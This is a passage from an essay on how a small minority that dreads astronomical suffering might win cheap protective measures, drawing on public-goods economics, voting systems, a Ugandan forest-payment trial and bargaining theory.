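The minority might still get part of the measure. If the sacrifice required rises in proportion to the amount of suffering prevented, a power share of 2 percent can achieve at most 13 percent of the full reduction. But the AI would presumably replace the easiest processes first, so the early reductions would require less sacrifice than the later ones. If the sacrifice rises with the square of the reduction, 2 percent can achieve a little over a third of it. Gloor gives 15 percent as an upper figure for the full reduction, so the true sacrifice could be much lower.

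Substitution fails when someone wants the harm itself. The fundamentalists mentioned earlier would see no point in punishing sinners painlessly, so a ban deprives them of all the value they see in the punishment.

In other cases, how much people give up by preventing the harm depends on why they value the thing that causes it. The robot animals in Tomasik's compromise might satisfy deep ecologists who mainly want the spectacle of wildlife. But he also quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who writes that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". An ecologist who agrees with Hettinger would consider the robots worthless. The minority therefore has to find out what people want from the ecosystem before it can tell whether they would lose much by accepting a substitute.

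### One provider or a hundred

A measure that requires very little of each person may still be hard to secure because so many people have to adopt it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that many public goods don't fit economists' traditional assumption that the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's contributions. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. With a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest counts, so every member of the community has a veto.

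Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that a single country able to deflect one would have enough reason to pay for it alone. Eradicating smallpox was closer to a weakest-link good, because an outbreak in any one country could have spread the disease to others again.

Suppose that each actor does its part with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others.

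| What prevents the harm | Protection with 1 actor | Protection with 100 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor succeeds | 99% chance | Almost certain |
| Each actor prevents its own share | 99% of the harm on average | 99% of the harm on average |
| Every actor succeeds | 99% chance | 37% chance |

The 37 percent chance that all 100 actors comply is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each actor could fail only about one time in 950. If the actors tended to fail for the same reasons, their failures would cluster and the chance would be higher than 37 percent, though never above 99 percent.

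Factory farming belongs in the middle row, since every farm that changes its methods spares its own animals. An AI that could fill the universe with miserable creatures belongs in the last row, because a single careless developer could create it. Many of the outcomes the minority fears most probably belong in the last row too.

When a measure works only if everyone complies, each actor can also demand far more than the measure costs it. Suppose 100 owners hold 98 percent of all resources in equal shares, and the measure would cost each of them half a percent of its holdings. A minority with the other 2 percent can afford to compensate them all, as in the earlier example of painless algorithms. But if 99 owners accept fair compensation, the last can hold out for almost everything the minority has left, or about 300 times its loss.

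With a best-shot good, the minority may need only the majority's permission to provide the protection itself. Its intense concern is useful here because others tend to wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be greatest with best-shot goods and least with weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who contributes too little to a weakest-link good reduces the amount available to everyone, including themselves, and nobody else can make up the difference.

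This encouraging result for weakest-link goods assumes that the contributors want the good. An indifferent actor has no reason to comply. A mildly concerned actor has a reason, but a weaker one than if it were the only contributor, because its compliance matters only if all the others comply. If there are 99 others and each complies with 99 percent probability, that happens about 37 percent of the time. An actor that would give up 0.4 percent for certain protection would then give up only about 0.15 percent.

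An actor that trusts the others less will give up less, and the others may reason in the same way. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies weakest-link goods under the assumption that each participant knows only its own costs. Several outcomes are stable in this case, and even the best is inefficient. A minority could sometimes help just by giving each actor good reason to believe that the others will comply.

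### Acting alone and acting early

A measure can cost a company much more if it adopts the measure alone than if its whole industry does. In an invented example, ten robotics companies of equal size could switch to a painless training method, which would raise their costs by 1 percent. If the law required all ten to switch, they would pass most of the cost on to their customers, and each might lose half a percent of its profits. A company that switched alone might lose a fifth of its profits to its competitors. The measure's cost share would be 0.5 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

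A company that would give up 1 percent to avoid the suffering would therefore support the law but refuse to go first. The minority could learn little from that refusal about how much the company cares. To find out, the minority would have to ask whether the company would accept a rule that also applied to its competitors.

Common rules can also let some people who always want more resources provide protection with little loss to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. If two such rivals each give up a tenth of their resources, neither falls behind the other, so neither loses anything they care about. If only one gives up a tenth, that rival may end up with fewer works than the other.

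Timing also affects how much people lose by providing protection. A simple example illustrates the earlier suggestion that people may be harder to satisfy once they are very rich. Suppose a person's ordinary needs take 10 units of resources and are worth 1,000 points when met, and each further unit is worth 1 point. With 20 units, the person has 1,010 points and would lose about 0.2 percent of them by giving up a tenth of the resources. With a million units, the person would lose almost 10 percent of their points by giving up a tenth.

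A minority with 2 percent of the power could obtain the measure in the first case but not in the second. It can take advantage of this through an early deal only if the other side isn't yet thinking about what it will want when it is rich. People who already care about the distant resources they expect to control would count the loss in full.

Acting early can also mean that fewer people have to agree. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up the universe is before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes. The parties could allocate different regions, or agree on a single design for all the probes to carry, which would stop anyone from cheating by taking extra territory.

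Negotiating later could be extremely slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, is 110 million light-years across. Tomasik imagines a congress at its centre. The most distant galaxies would send their representatives as digital signals, which would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to come back. A trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds of negotiation.

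An early agreement would still have to last. Tomasik doubts that digital minds which learn and change for billions of years would keep their original goals. If their values drifted apart, a measure that once required little sacrifice from anyone could come to require a lot from some of them.

### Paying forest owners in Uganda

Economists have measured what some ordinary kinds of protection cost, though no one has done so for preventing an astronomical catastrophe. One of the most careful studies, *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017), tested payments to forest owners in western Uganda. The owners cut down trees to grow crops, to sell timber and charcoal, or to pay for sudden expenses such as hospital bills, not to harm the climate.

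The study covered 1,099 forest owners in 121 villages. Public lotteries selected 60 of the villages, where a local conservation group offered owners 70,000 Ugandan shillings (about $28) per hectare for each year they left their forest standing. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest, and the group's monitors made spot checks. The programme ran from 2011 to 2013. The researchers measured tree cover with satellite images detailed enough to detect the loss of single trees.

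After about a year and a half, tree cover had fallen by 9.1 percent in the villages without payments and 4.2 percent in the villages with them. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) compared the same villages in December 2016, about three years after the payments stopped.

| | Villages offered payments | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
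| Tree cover lost during the programme | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Total lost by December 2016 | 37.4% | 46.6% |
| Yearly loss during the programme | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Yearly loss afterwards | 7.4% | 8.3% |

The owners resumed clearing once the money stopped, but they did not catch up with the other villages. The gap between the two groups grew from 4.9 to 9.2 percentage points, although the World Bank researchers could not rule out that it had stayed the same. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, a separate, non-randomised comparison of 268 people, also indicates that the effect on clearing had disappeared four years after the programme ended, but the earlier gains remained.

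Vorlaufer and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, studied the long-term effects of the payments and found no sign that they had weakened the owners' own motivation to protect the forest. Such a loss of motivation could have left the forest worse off once the payments ended.

The protection was cheap for those who paid for it. Delaying the release of a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about $0.46, of which $0.20 went to the owners and about $0.26 to monitoring, marketing and administration. Jayachandran and colleagues very tentatively estimate that a permanent programme could prevent emissions for $2.60 a tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency's middle estimate of the damage from a tonne was $39.

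The average owner had about 2 hectares of forest and could earn $56 a year for protecting it, which was 5 percent of mean household income and 16 percent of the median. In the year before the study, owners had earned an average of $44 from timber products, although only 29 percent had earned anything. A concession that costs a rich buyer almost nothing can therefore be a significant part of a poor household's income.

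Some of the burden fell on people who received no payment. In the villages without the programme, 43 percent of owners let others gather firewood in their forest, and the share was 17 percentage points lower in the villages with it. Jayachandran and colleagues note that the people who lost access were often poorer than the owners, and suggest that future programmes might pay them too. A minority that counts only its payments to owners would underestimate the burden its measure imposes.

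Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled. Most of the others did not know about the programme, did not understand it, or missed the day when the group collected contracts, so price was not the main obstacle. Some feared the offer was a trick to take their land, and others preferred to cut down their trees. Cheap protection may therefore go unsold because owners haven't heard of the offer or don't trust the buyer.

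The programme worked partly because some of the owners who enrolled would otherwise have cleared trees. If the 32 percent of owners least likely to clear their forest had enrolled instead, the payments would have saved no trees. The programme also avoided the perverse incentive created by the HFC-23 credits, because owners could not create extra primary forest and then be paid to spare it.

We should be careful about applying these results to catastrophes. Every tree left standing helps, so the programme could roughly halve the loss of tree cover even though two-thirds of the owners stayed out. If any one owner could have destroyed the whole forest, enrolling a third would have provided very little protection. Delaying carbon emissions also has a definite value, since the trees keep their carbon in the meantime. Delaying a catastrophe is useful too, but if the danger returns when the payments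 stop, the minority has to keep paying or use the time to find a lasting solution.

The trial was also too small to show what would happen if everyone took part. Its villages supplied a national market for timber and charcoal, so buyers could go elsewhere. Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that clearing had shifted to nearby land, but could not check the rest of the country. A programme covering all of Uganda's private forests could make timber scarcer and more expensive, and owners would then need larger payments to leave their trees standing.

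## How much power a small minority has under different decision rules

The forest owners in Uganda accepted a deal because they wanted the conservation group's money. A minority that wants a rule for a whole society is often in a weaker position, because it has little to offer except its votes. The same number of votes can give it a third of the power in a legislature or none, depending on how the legislature makes decisions and how the other votes are divided.

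### Majority rule on a single issue

Under simple majority rule, a voter who dreads an outcome has no more influence than one who barely cares. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) illustrates this with 100 citizens voting on three proposals. A group of 55 wants all three to pass, and the other 45 want all three to fail. The table shows how much each citizen gains from getting their way.

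| Proposal | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 | Total for the 55 | Total for the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

All three proposals pass, even though the smaller group has far more to lose from the third than the larger group has to gain. The 45 are nearly half the population but have no voting power. They would lose every vote however many proposals there were, and they cannot trade votes because the 55 already win everything and would be worse off after any concession.

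The majority that a small minority bargains with is usually less united than this. Its members may disagree about taxes, roads and schools, and those disagreements make the minority's votes worth having. A minority that faces a united majority has to rely on money, legal rights or goodwill.

Majority rule can also take away things the minority already has. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority could ban activities that it does not especially value but a minority values highly. For example, voters who want only a pleasant Milky Way might prohibit settling other galaxies because the idea seems strange to them. The ban would deprive total utilitarians of nearly everything they want, even though those voters would lose almost nothing by allowing the settlement.

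The power to ban things would also let a mildly concerned majority outlaw torture in every territory. A constitution that stopped majorities from interfering with anyone's projects would protect people who want to fill galaxies with happy beings, but it would also protect anyone who wanted to fill a galaxy with miserable beings.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people may vote to show loyalty to a social group instead of judging the proposal. A measure that requires almost no sacrifice from the majority could then fail because a rival party proposed it.

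### Power in few hands

Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that so few people will hold power that none of them has the right values. The same reasoning applies to a concerned minority. Suppose one person in 1,000 cares enough about the worst-case outcome to bargain over it, and the people who share power are a random sample of the population.

| People sharing power equally | Chance that at least one is concerned | Power of each person |
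|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.01% |

On average, concerned people hold a thousandth of the power in every row. Suppose a protective measure would take away 0.05 percent of what the others value, and the concerned people need 0.05 percent of the power to secure it. With 10,000 people in power, there is about a 97 percent chance that the concerned ones hold at least that much. With ten people in power, there is a 1 percent chance that one of them is concerned, and that person has 200 times the power needed. In the other 99 percent of cases, no one in power asks for the measure. The minority needs only a small share of power to get such a compromise, so a reliable small share helps it more than a slim chance of a large one.

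Some of the traits that help people gain great power may make them less concerned about others. But a single ruler with mild concern could adopt a measure without persuading anyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, by working out what is valuable and coming to care about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are sceptical, because people may have no interest in acting on what they would conclude after long reflection, even if superintelligent advisers explained it to them.

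### Why two seats can be worth as much as 49

A party's power in a legislature can differ greatly from its share of the seats. In 1954, the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this power. They considered every order in which the parties could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the party that turns the coalition from losing to winning is *pivotal*. A party's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal.

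Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass a bill together but none can alone, so whichever party joins second is pivotal. The parties can join in six possible orders, and each party comes second in two of them. The party with two seats therefore has an index of one-third, the same as each of the larger parties.

With 60, 38 and 2 seats, the largest party can pass everything by itself. It is pivotal in all six orders, so the small party's index is zero.

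A higher threshold can reverse the small party's fortunes.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Small party's index with 49, 49 and 2 seats | Small party's index with 60, 38 and 2 seats |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 61 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a bill needs 61 votes, the party with 60 seats needs one partner, and the two-seat party is enough. In the evenly divided chamber, the small party's votes can't change the result under the same rule, because the two large parties need each other to reach 61 and don't need anyone else. Supermajority rules therefore don't reliably help small minorities, but a unanimity rule does because it gives every party a veto.

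The small party's best asset in the evenly divided chamber is that it wants so little. Each large party needs a partner, and its main rival would presumably demand a large part of the government's programme. A party that asks only for one protective measure that is easy to grant is a much better partner. But if two seats moved from one large party to the other, the seats would be 51, 47 and 2, and the small party's index would fall from a third to zero. The large parties could also agree to ignore the small one. The index doesn't account for this because it treats every order in which parties might join a coalition as equally likely, regardless of which parties prefer to work together.

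The index also differs from the power share, p. A party with two seats has no chance of running the country by itself, so it would be a mistake to use one-third as p in the earlier condition and conclude that the majority would give up a third of what it values.

### Trading votes

A minority without the balance of power can still offer to vote for things that other groups want in return for their votes. Tomasik lists this kind of trading in legislatures among the places where people already compromise a great deal. Casella and Palfrey (2018) report in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock claimed in 1962 that vote trading must lead to better outcomes for all, because it lets voters express how strongly they feel.

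An invented legislature of three people shows how it works. Dana wants a protective measure, Eli wants a new harbour, and Flora wants neither.

| | Protective measure | Harbour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Eli | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Flora | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each proposal would fail by two votes to one. If Dana votes for the harbour and Eli votes for the protective measure, both pass. Dana gets her measure even though the other two were slightly against it. She and Eli each gain 4, and the three of them together gain 6.

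Flora loses 2 because of a deal she had no part in. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that such losses can add up until everyone is worse off. Suppose each of the three legislators has two pet projects, and every project is worth 3 to the legislator who wants it and −2 to each of the others. Dana and Eli each agree to support one of the other's projects, so each gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1. Dana then makes the same deal with Flora, and so does Eli. All six projects pass. Each legislator has gained 6 from their own projects and lost 8 from the other four, so they would all have been better off if nobody had traded.

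Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, but that systematic trading can produce this paradox. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, extended the analysis to decisions that require everyone's consent and found a paradox there too.

The paradox in this example arises because each project does more harm than good in total. A measure that protects the minority from something it dreads and does little harm to others is more like Dana's measure in the first example, where the total benefit far exceeds the harm. The danger for the minority is what it has to support in return. If it gets its safeguard by voting for a dozen wasteful projects, the harm they do to everyone has to be weighed against the protection it gains.

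Casella and Palfrey (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion than Riker and Brams. They treated votes as physical ballots that people can exchange, and assumed that people trade only when everyone involved gains immediately. Some sequence of such trades always leads to a stable allocation of votes, from which no group can gain by trading further. If groups of any size can trade, a stable result is also Pareto optimal. In the example with six projects, the three legislators could meet and cancel everything. Riker and Brams had considered only trades between pairs, and no pair in the example would gain by undoing its own deal.

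Casella and Palfrey also show that when there are only two proposals and everyone starts with one vote on each, trading can change the final result only to one that a majority prefers to the original. Dana succeeded because she and Eli were two voters out of three. A group with 2 percent of the votes would have to find a package that another 49 percent also preferred to the original result. With more than two proposals, trading can lead to less popular results, and can even replace an outcome that a majority prefers to every alternative.

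Real people trade votes less effectively than the theory assumes. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) put students at Columbia University into committees of five that decided two or three proposals. Everyone could see how much each member would gain or lose. Before each decision, the students had a few minutes to offer a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another.

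The committee made at least one trade in 96 percent of cases. Between 64 and 76 percent of the final vote allocations were stable, depending on the set of proposals, and students tended to end up with more votes on the proposals they cared about most. But trading often didn't change the decisions. Many trades gave a student an extra vote on an important proposal without changing which side would win. A minority that collects votes this way may feel stronger but still fail to pass its measure.

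Buying votes may not help a rich minority. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) analyses a market in which any trading leads to dictatorship, with one person controlling the decision, and the average result is worse than under simple majority rule. A buyer who falls just short of a majority has wasted the money, and once someone has a majority, all the other votes are worthless.

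A minority's power also depends on who trades the votes. Casella, Palfrey and Turban, in *Vote Trading with and without Party Leaders*, compared trades arranged by the leaders of two opposed groups with trades in an open market. Given how strongly people feel, the minority wins too rarely when leaders trade and too often in the market. Casella and Macé (2021), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, reviewed this research and found that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient. They were more encouraged by systems that let people move their own votes from one decision to another.

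### Saving votes for what matters most

*Storable votes* let people put more votes on the proposals they care about most. In the version that Casella, Palfrey and Riezman studied, every voter must cast one regular vote on each proposal and also has a stock of bonus votes to use on any of them. Everyone gets the same number of bonus votes, so the system treats minority and majority voters alike.

Suppose a committee has three majority members and two minority members, and the two groups disagree about two proposals. Each member has one regular vote on each proposal and two bonus votes to use on either. The minority cares a great deal about the first proposal, so it uses all four of its bonus votes there and casts six votes in total. The majority cares less and uses only two of its six bonus votes, so it loses by six to five. On the second proposal, the minority has only its two regular votes,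 and the majority uses its four remaining bonus votes to win by seven to two.

If the majority had cared more about the first proposal, it could have used four bonus votes and won seven to six. So the minority wins only when it feels strongly and the majority does not, which is when a compromise requires little sacrifice from the majority. Neither side has to negotiate or trust the other to keep a promise.

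Casella and colleagues tested the system with students at the California Institute of Technology, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Princeton. Most committees had a majority of three and a minority of two, and one session used a majority of five and a minority of four. For each vote, a computer assigned each student a value between 1 and 100, which was the number of points the student earned if their side won. Students later exchanged their points for money. In some sessions, everyone on the same side had the same value for a given proposal. In others, each student had a separate value, so members of the same side could disagree about which proposal mattered more.

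| | Same values within each group | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Votes won by the minority | 22–26% | about 15%, or 23% with groups of five and four |
| Minority member's earnings from votes, relative to a majority member's | 32–44% | 16–20%, or 30% with groups of five and four |
| Change in total welfare compared with simple majority rule | +2 points | −10 points |

Under simple majority rule, the minority would have won nothing. In the last row, 0 is the result of deciding at random and 100 is the result of always choosing the side with more to gain in total. When the minority's members agreed on what mattered most, storable votes helped them while reducing the total benefit to everyone only slightly, or even raising it a little. A minority that dreads one particular outcome fits this case well.

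*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used field data to estimate the effect of a bonus vote in elections with several contests. A minority with particularly intense preferences would have a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did, there would be an 85 to 95 percent chance that total welfare would rise. Some American towns use a related system, cumulative voting, which lets people give several votes to one candidate. Courts have recommended it where minorities had been denied fair representation in local elections.

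However, the minorities in the laboratory were large. In Casella, Palfrey and Riezman's main equilibrium, with two proposals and two bonus votes per voter, the minority never wins if it makes up less than 25 percent of the voters. When members of each group share the same values, the minority needs at least 40 percent to win anything.

The smaller a minority is, the more proposals it needs to save votes from. Suppose 2 people face 98, and everyone receives one vote for each of 50 proposals and may store all of them. If the two use all their votes on one proposal, they win it by 100 to 98, provided the majority spreads its votes evenly. They then have no say in the other 49 decisions, which only people who care overwhelmingly about one issue would accept. They would still lose if the majority moved a few extra votes to that proposal, so the method works only when the majority hardly minds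 losing it.

### Buying votes at a rising price

*Quadratic voting* makes it more expensive to concentrate votes on one proposal. A person's votes on a proposal cost the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Some versions use money, and others give everyone the same budget of credits.

A voter with 100 credits might cast nine votes for a protective measure (81 credits), four against a new tax (16 credits) and one for a park (1 credit), with 2 credits left over. Her second vote on the tax cost 3 credits, and her ninth on the protective measure cost 17. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people have a reason to stop when the next one is no longer worth its price. If everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result, someone who cares three times as much about a proposal will buy roughly three times as many votes,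 so the side that cares more in total tends to win.

A fixed budget limits how much this helps a very small minority. If the same 2 people facing 98 others each spend all 100 of their credits on the protective measure, they have 20 votes between them. They win if the others do not vote on the measure, but they lose if 21 of the others each spend a single credit to oppose it.

A minority of two would need 50 votes each to outvote 98 opponents who cast one vote each. With storable votes, they could save 50 votes each, but under quadratic voting they would each need 2,500 credits. Someone who dreads an outcome 50 times as much as her neighbours dislike the protective measure cannot express this with a budget of 100 credits. A version of quadratic voting that uses money has no such limit, but it gives the rich more influence.

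Governments and legislators have mostly used quadratic voting to set priorities. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank bills competing for limited funds, and Taiwan has used it to choose among projects in its Presidential Hackathon. In both cases, participants chose among proposals that many of them wanted. These cases are evidence that people can understand and use the system, but they don't show that a hostile or indifferent legislature would let a small minority win with it.

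### Minorities that never yield

A minority can sometimes change what everyone does, without votes, payments or negotiation, by accepting only one option. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's best-known example is that many soft drinks in the United States are kosher, although few Americans keep kosher. People who keep kosher will buy only kosher drinks, and most other people don't mind whether a drink is kosher, so a manufacturer can sell to both groups by making only the kosher version.

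Suppose a company sells a million bottles at a profit of 20 cents each, and 1 percent of its customers insist on kosher drinks. If making each bottle kosher costs an extra tenth of a cent, the company spends $1,000 to keep $2,000 of profit. The change stops being worthwhile if the extra cost rises above 1 percent of the profit on each bottle. This is the same condition, c ≤ p, except that p is now the minority's share of sales instead of its chance of winning a fight.

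A small minority can have much more power when it mixes with the majority. Suppose 1 percent of people insist on kosher drinks, and people buy drinks for random gatherings, choosing one drink that suits everybody. About 9.6 percent of gatherings of ten will include someone who insists on kosher, as will 63 percent of gatherings of 100. A company whose drinks aren't kosher could then lose nearly 10 percent or even most of its sales, instead of 1 percent. If people who keep kosher live in one neighbourhood and only meet one another, they affect 1 percent of sales and the company can supply them separately.

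The physicist Serge Galam has studied how opinions spread through similar gatherings. In a simple model of this kind, people repeatedly meet in random groups of three, and everyone adopts the majority's opinion except for stubborn supporters of one view, who never change their minds. Let x be the share of people who currently hold that view and a the share who are stubborn supporters of it. After the next round of meetings, the share who hold it is

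3x² − 2x³ + a(1 − x)².

The first two terms cover groups in which at least two of the three people hold the view. The last term covers stubborn people who are outnumbered but keep their opinion. If stubborn people make up 10 percent of the population and almost nobody else agrees with them at the start, support for the view settles at about 11.5 percent. If they make up more than about 17 percent, the view always spreads to everyone.

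This threshold is much higher than the 1 percent of customers in the drinks example because the groups make decisions differently. A single guest who refuses other drinks can decide what a party of ten buys, while a stubborn person in Galam's kind of model has to win a local majority to convert anyone. The majority's indifference also matters. If people meet in groups of four and adopt the minority's view whenever they split evenly, the view takes over once about 23 percent of people hold it, even if none of them is stubborn.

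The mechanism therefore needs a minority that never yields and a majority that hardly minds, and the two groups must mix enough that it is easier to serve everyone the same thing. The last two conditions often don't hold for vegetarians. Many people would object if a restaurant served no meat, and the restaurant can easily add a vegetarian dish instead. A separate option satisfies people who only want to avoid a product, but not people who want to protect the animals used to make it, because the other customers go on consuming it.

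Refusal is also useless against harms the minority has no part in. People can refuse to buy robots trained with a painful algorithm, but they have much less influence over a company that uses the algorithm only for its own research. Another group may be just as stubborn in the opposite direction.

### Vetoes protect bad causes too

A formal veto lets a minority block a decision even when the majority strongly objects, but people with terrible aims can use it too. For decades, Southern senators in the United States blocked anti-lynching bills with the filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote by prolonging debate. Because the rule gave weight to their intense opposition, it helped them leave other people unprotected.

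A veto also favours the status quo. If a company's committee must unanimously approve a painful training method before it can be used, one concerned member can block it. But one member who profits from the method can keep it going if the company already uses it and a ban needs unanimous approval. Vetoes are therefore much more useful against new dangers than against harms that are already widespread, such as factory farming.

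Even in favourable cases, a veto over everything gives its holder an incentive to block popular measures in order to extract concessions. A veto limited to specific harms, such as the creation of suffering minds, gives the holder less to bargain with but also less opportunity for extortion. Storable votes give weaker protection, since a majority that cares enough can overrule the minority.

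## Whether cheap deals are struck and kept

A minority with a veto or a block of votes has something to bargain with, but it may still fail to get a deal. Tomasik asks why opposed campaigns so rarely agree to cancel out part of their spending, as Ord proposed for the two sides of the gun-control debate. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or the less effective side may insist on a one-for-one ratio because accepting any other would mean admitting its weakness. Donors may also care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. Tomasik has no data to decide among these explanations, but political scientists and economists have studied more generally why people miss deals that would help both sides.

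### Three reasons why states fight

War is costly, so two states that could foresee its result would do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. A bargain that both sides prefer to fighting almost always exists, as it did for the ecologists and welfarists.

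Hidden information can stop the two sides from finding a deal both would accept. If each state is sure it would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. A minority can fail to get a deal for the same reason. Suppose it has a 3 percent chance of winning a fight and asks for a measure that would take 2 percent of what the majority values. Both would gain from the deal, but the majority doesn't know about the minority's new allies, so it puts the minority's chance at 1 percent and refuses.

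The majority may not believe a minority that says it has allies, because a minority without any would say the same. Naming the allies might also help the majority win them over. Fearon argues that states keep quiet or exaggerate for much the same reasons.

Some parties also knowingly risk having their offer rejected. Suppose one of the two states makes a single demand, which the other must accept or fight. War would cost the first state $4 and the second between nothing and $20, with every amount equally likely, and only the second state knows how much it would lose. The second state would always accept a demand for $50, but the first gets $53.20 on average by demanding $58, even though that demand leads to war 40 percent of the time. In a model of this kind, Fearon proves that letting the second state speak beforehand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the first state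 doesn't pick its demand at random.

If war would cost the first state $20, it would play safe and ask for $50. A minority that dreads failure is in the same position and has good reason to ask for little. A majority that would lose little if negotiations failed can risk asking for more, so a cheap deal is probably safer when the minority proposes the terms.

Reputation gives the majority another reason to refuse. Fearon notes that a leader may choose a damaging war because a concession would make other states think he is easy to push around. A majority that expects requests from 250 groups might turn down a measure that would require little sacrifice, to avoid encouraging the other 249.

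States may also fail to agree because they can't trust each other to keep the bargain. A state that is gaining power would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing binds it to that promise. Its declining rival may attack now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. According to Fearon, German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing power in this way. A minority that stops competing for control is like the declining state, since it gives up its strength first and then depends on the majority's restraint.

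A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A majority might reject a cheap safeguard for the same reason. For example, a safeguard that lets the minority's inspectors into every laboratory also gives the minority information it could use in the next dispute. A minority can more easily get measures that protect what it cares about without increasing its power.

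Finally, some stakes seem impossible to divide. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three explanations, because the two sides can usually add money to the deal, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because the two sides could always draw lots if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

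A ban that protects nobody unless everyone obeys it is indivisible in this sense. If Nash's rule would give the minority 57 percent of such a measure, the two sides could hold a lottery with a 57 percent chance of a complete ban. But a lottery would do little to satisfy people whose main aim is to rule out the worst case, and the majority might ignore the result if it lost.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Likewise, we can use hidden information and weak commitments to identify which deals on protective measures are at risk, but not to predict which will fail.

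### Bargaining over hidden values

Fearon's first problem has a precise counterpart in economics. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller and a buyer who each know only what the deal is worth to themselves. Either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. If the range of the seller's possible costs overlaps the range of the buyer's possible values, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through.

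In a standard example of bargaining between a seller and a buyer, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither depends on the other. Here the seller is a majority that would bear the cost of a protective measure, and the buyer is a minority that would pay for it. The deal is worthwhile whenever the minority's value exceeds the majority's cost, which happens half the time. But the majority gains by overstating its cost, and the minority by understating its value.

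A mediator could remove the temptation to lie by charging the minority the majority's cost and paying the majority the minority's value. A side that lied could then only lose a good deal or get stuck with a bad one, because its lie would not change its own price. But the mediator would pay out more than it collects on every deal. The shortfall equals the whole gain from the deal and averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

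Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example is for each side to name a price. If the minority offers more than the majority asks, the price is halfway between the two, and otherwise there is no deal. A rational majority asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and a rational minority offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12, so they agree only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Suppose the measure would cost the majority 0.45 and is worth 0.6 to the minority. The majority asks for 0.55, the minority offers about 0.48, and they miss a deal that would have gained them 0.15 in total.

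| | Worthwhile deals that go through | Possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows both numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Best procedure with hidden numbers | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2, take it or leave it | 50% | 75% |

Nearly half of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the deals that succeed still capture most of the possible gains. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) puts the captured gains at 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. That share can be lower under other distributions of costs and values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in the worst cases it can do no better.

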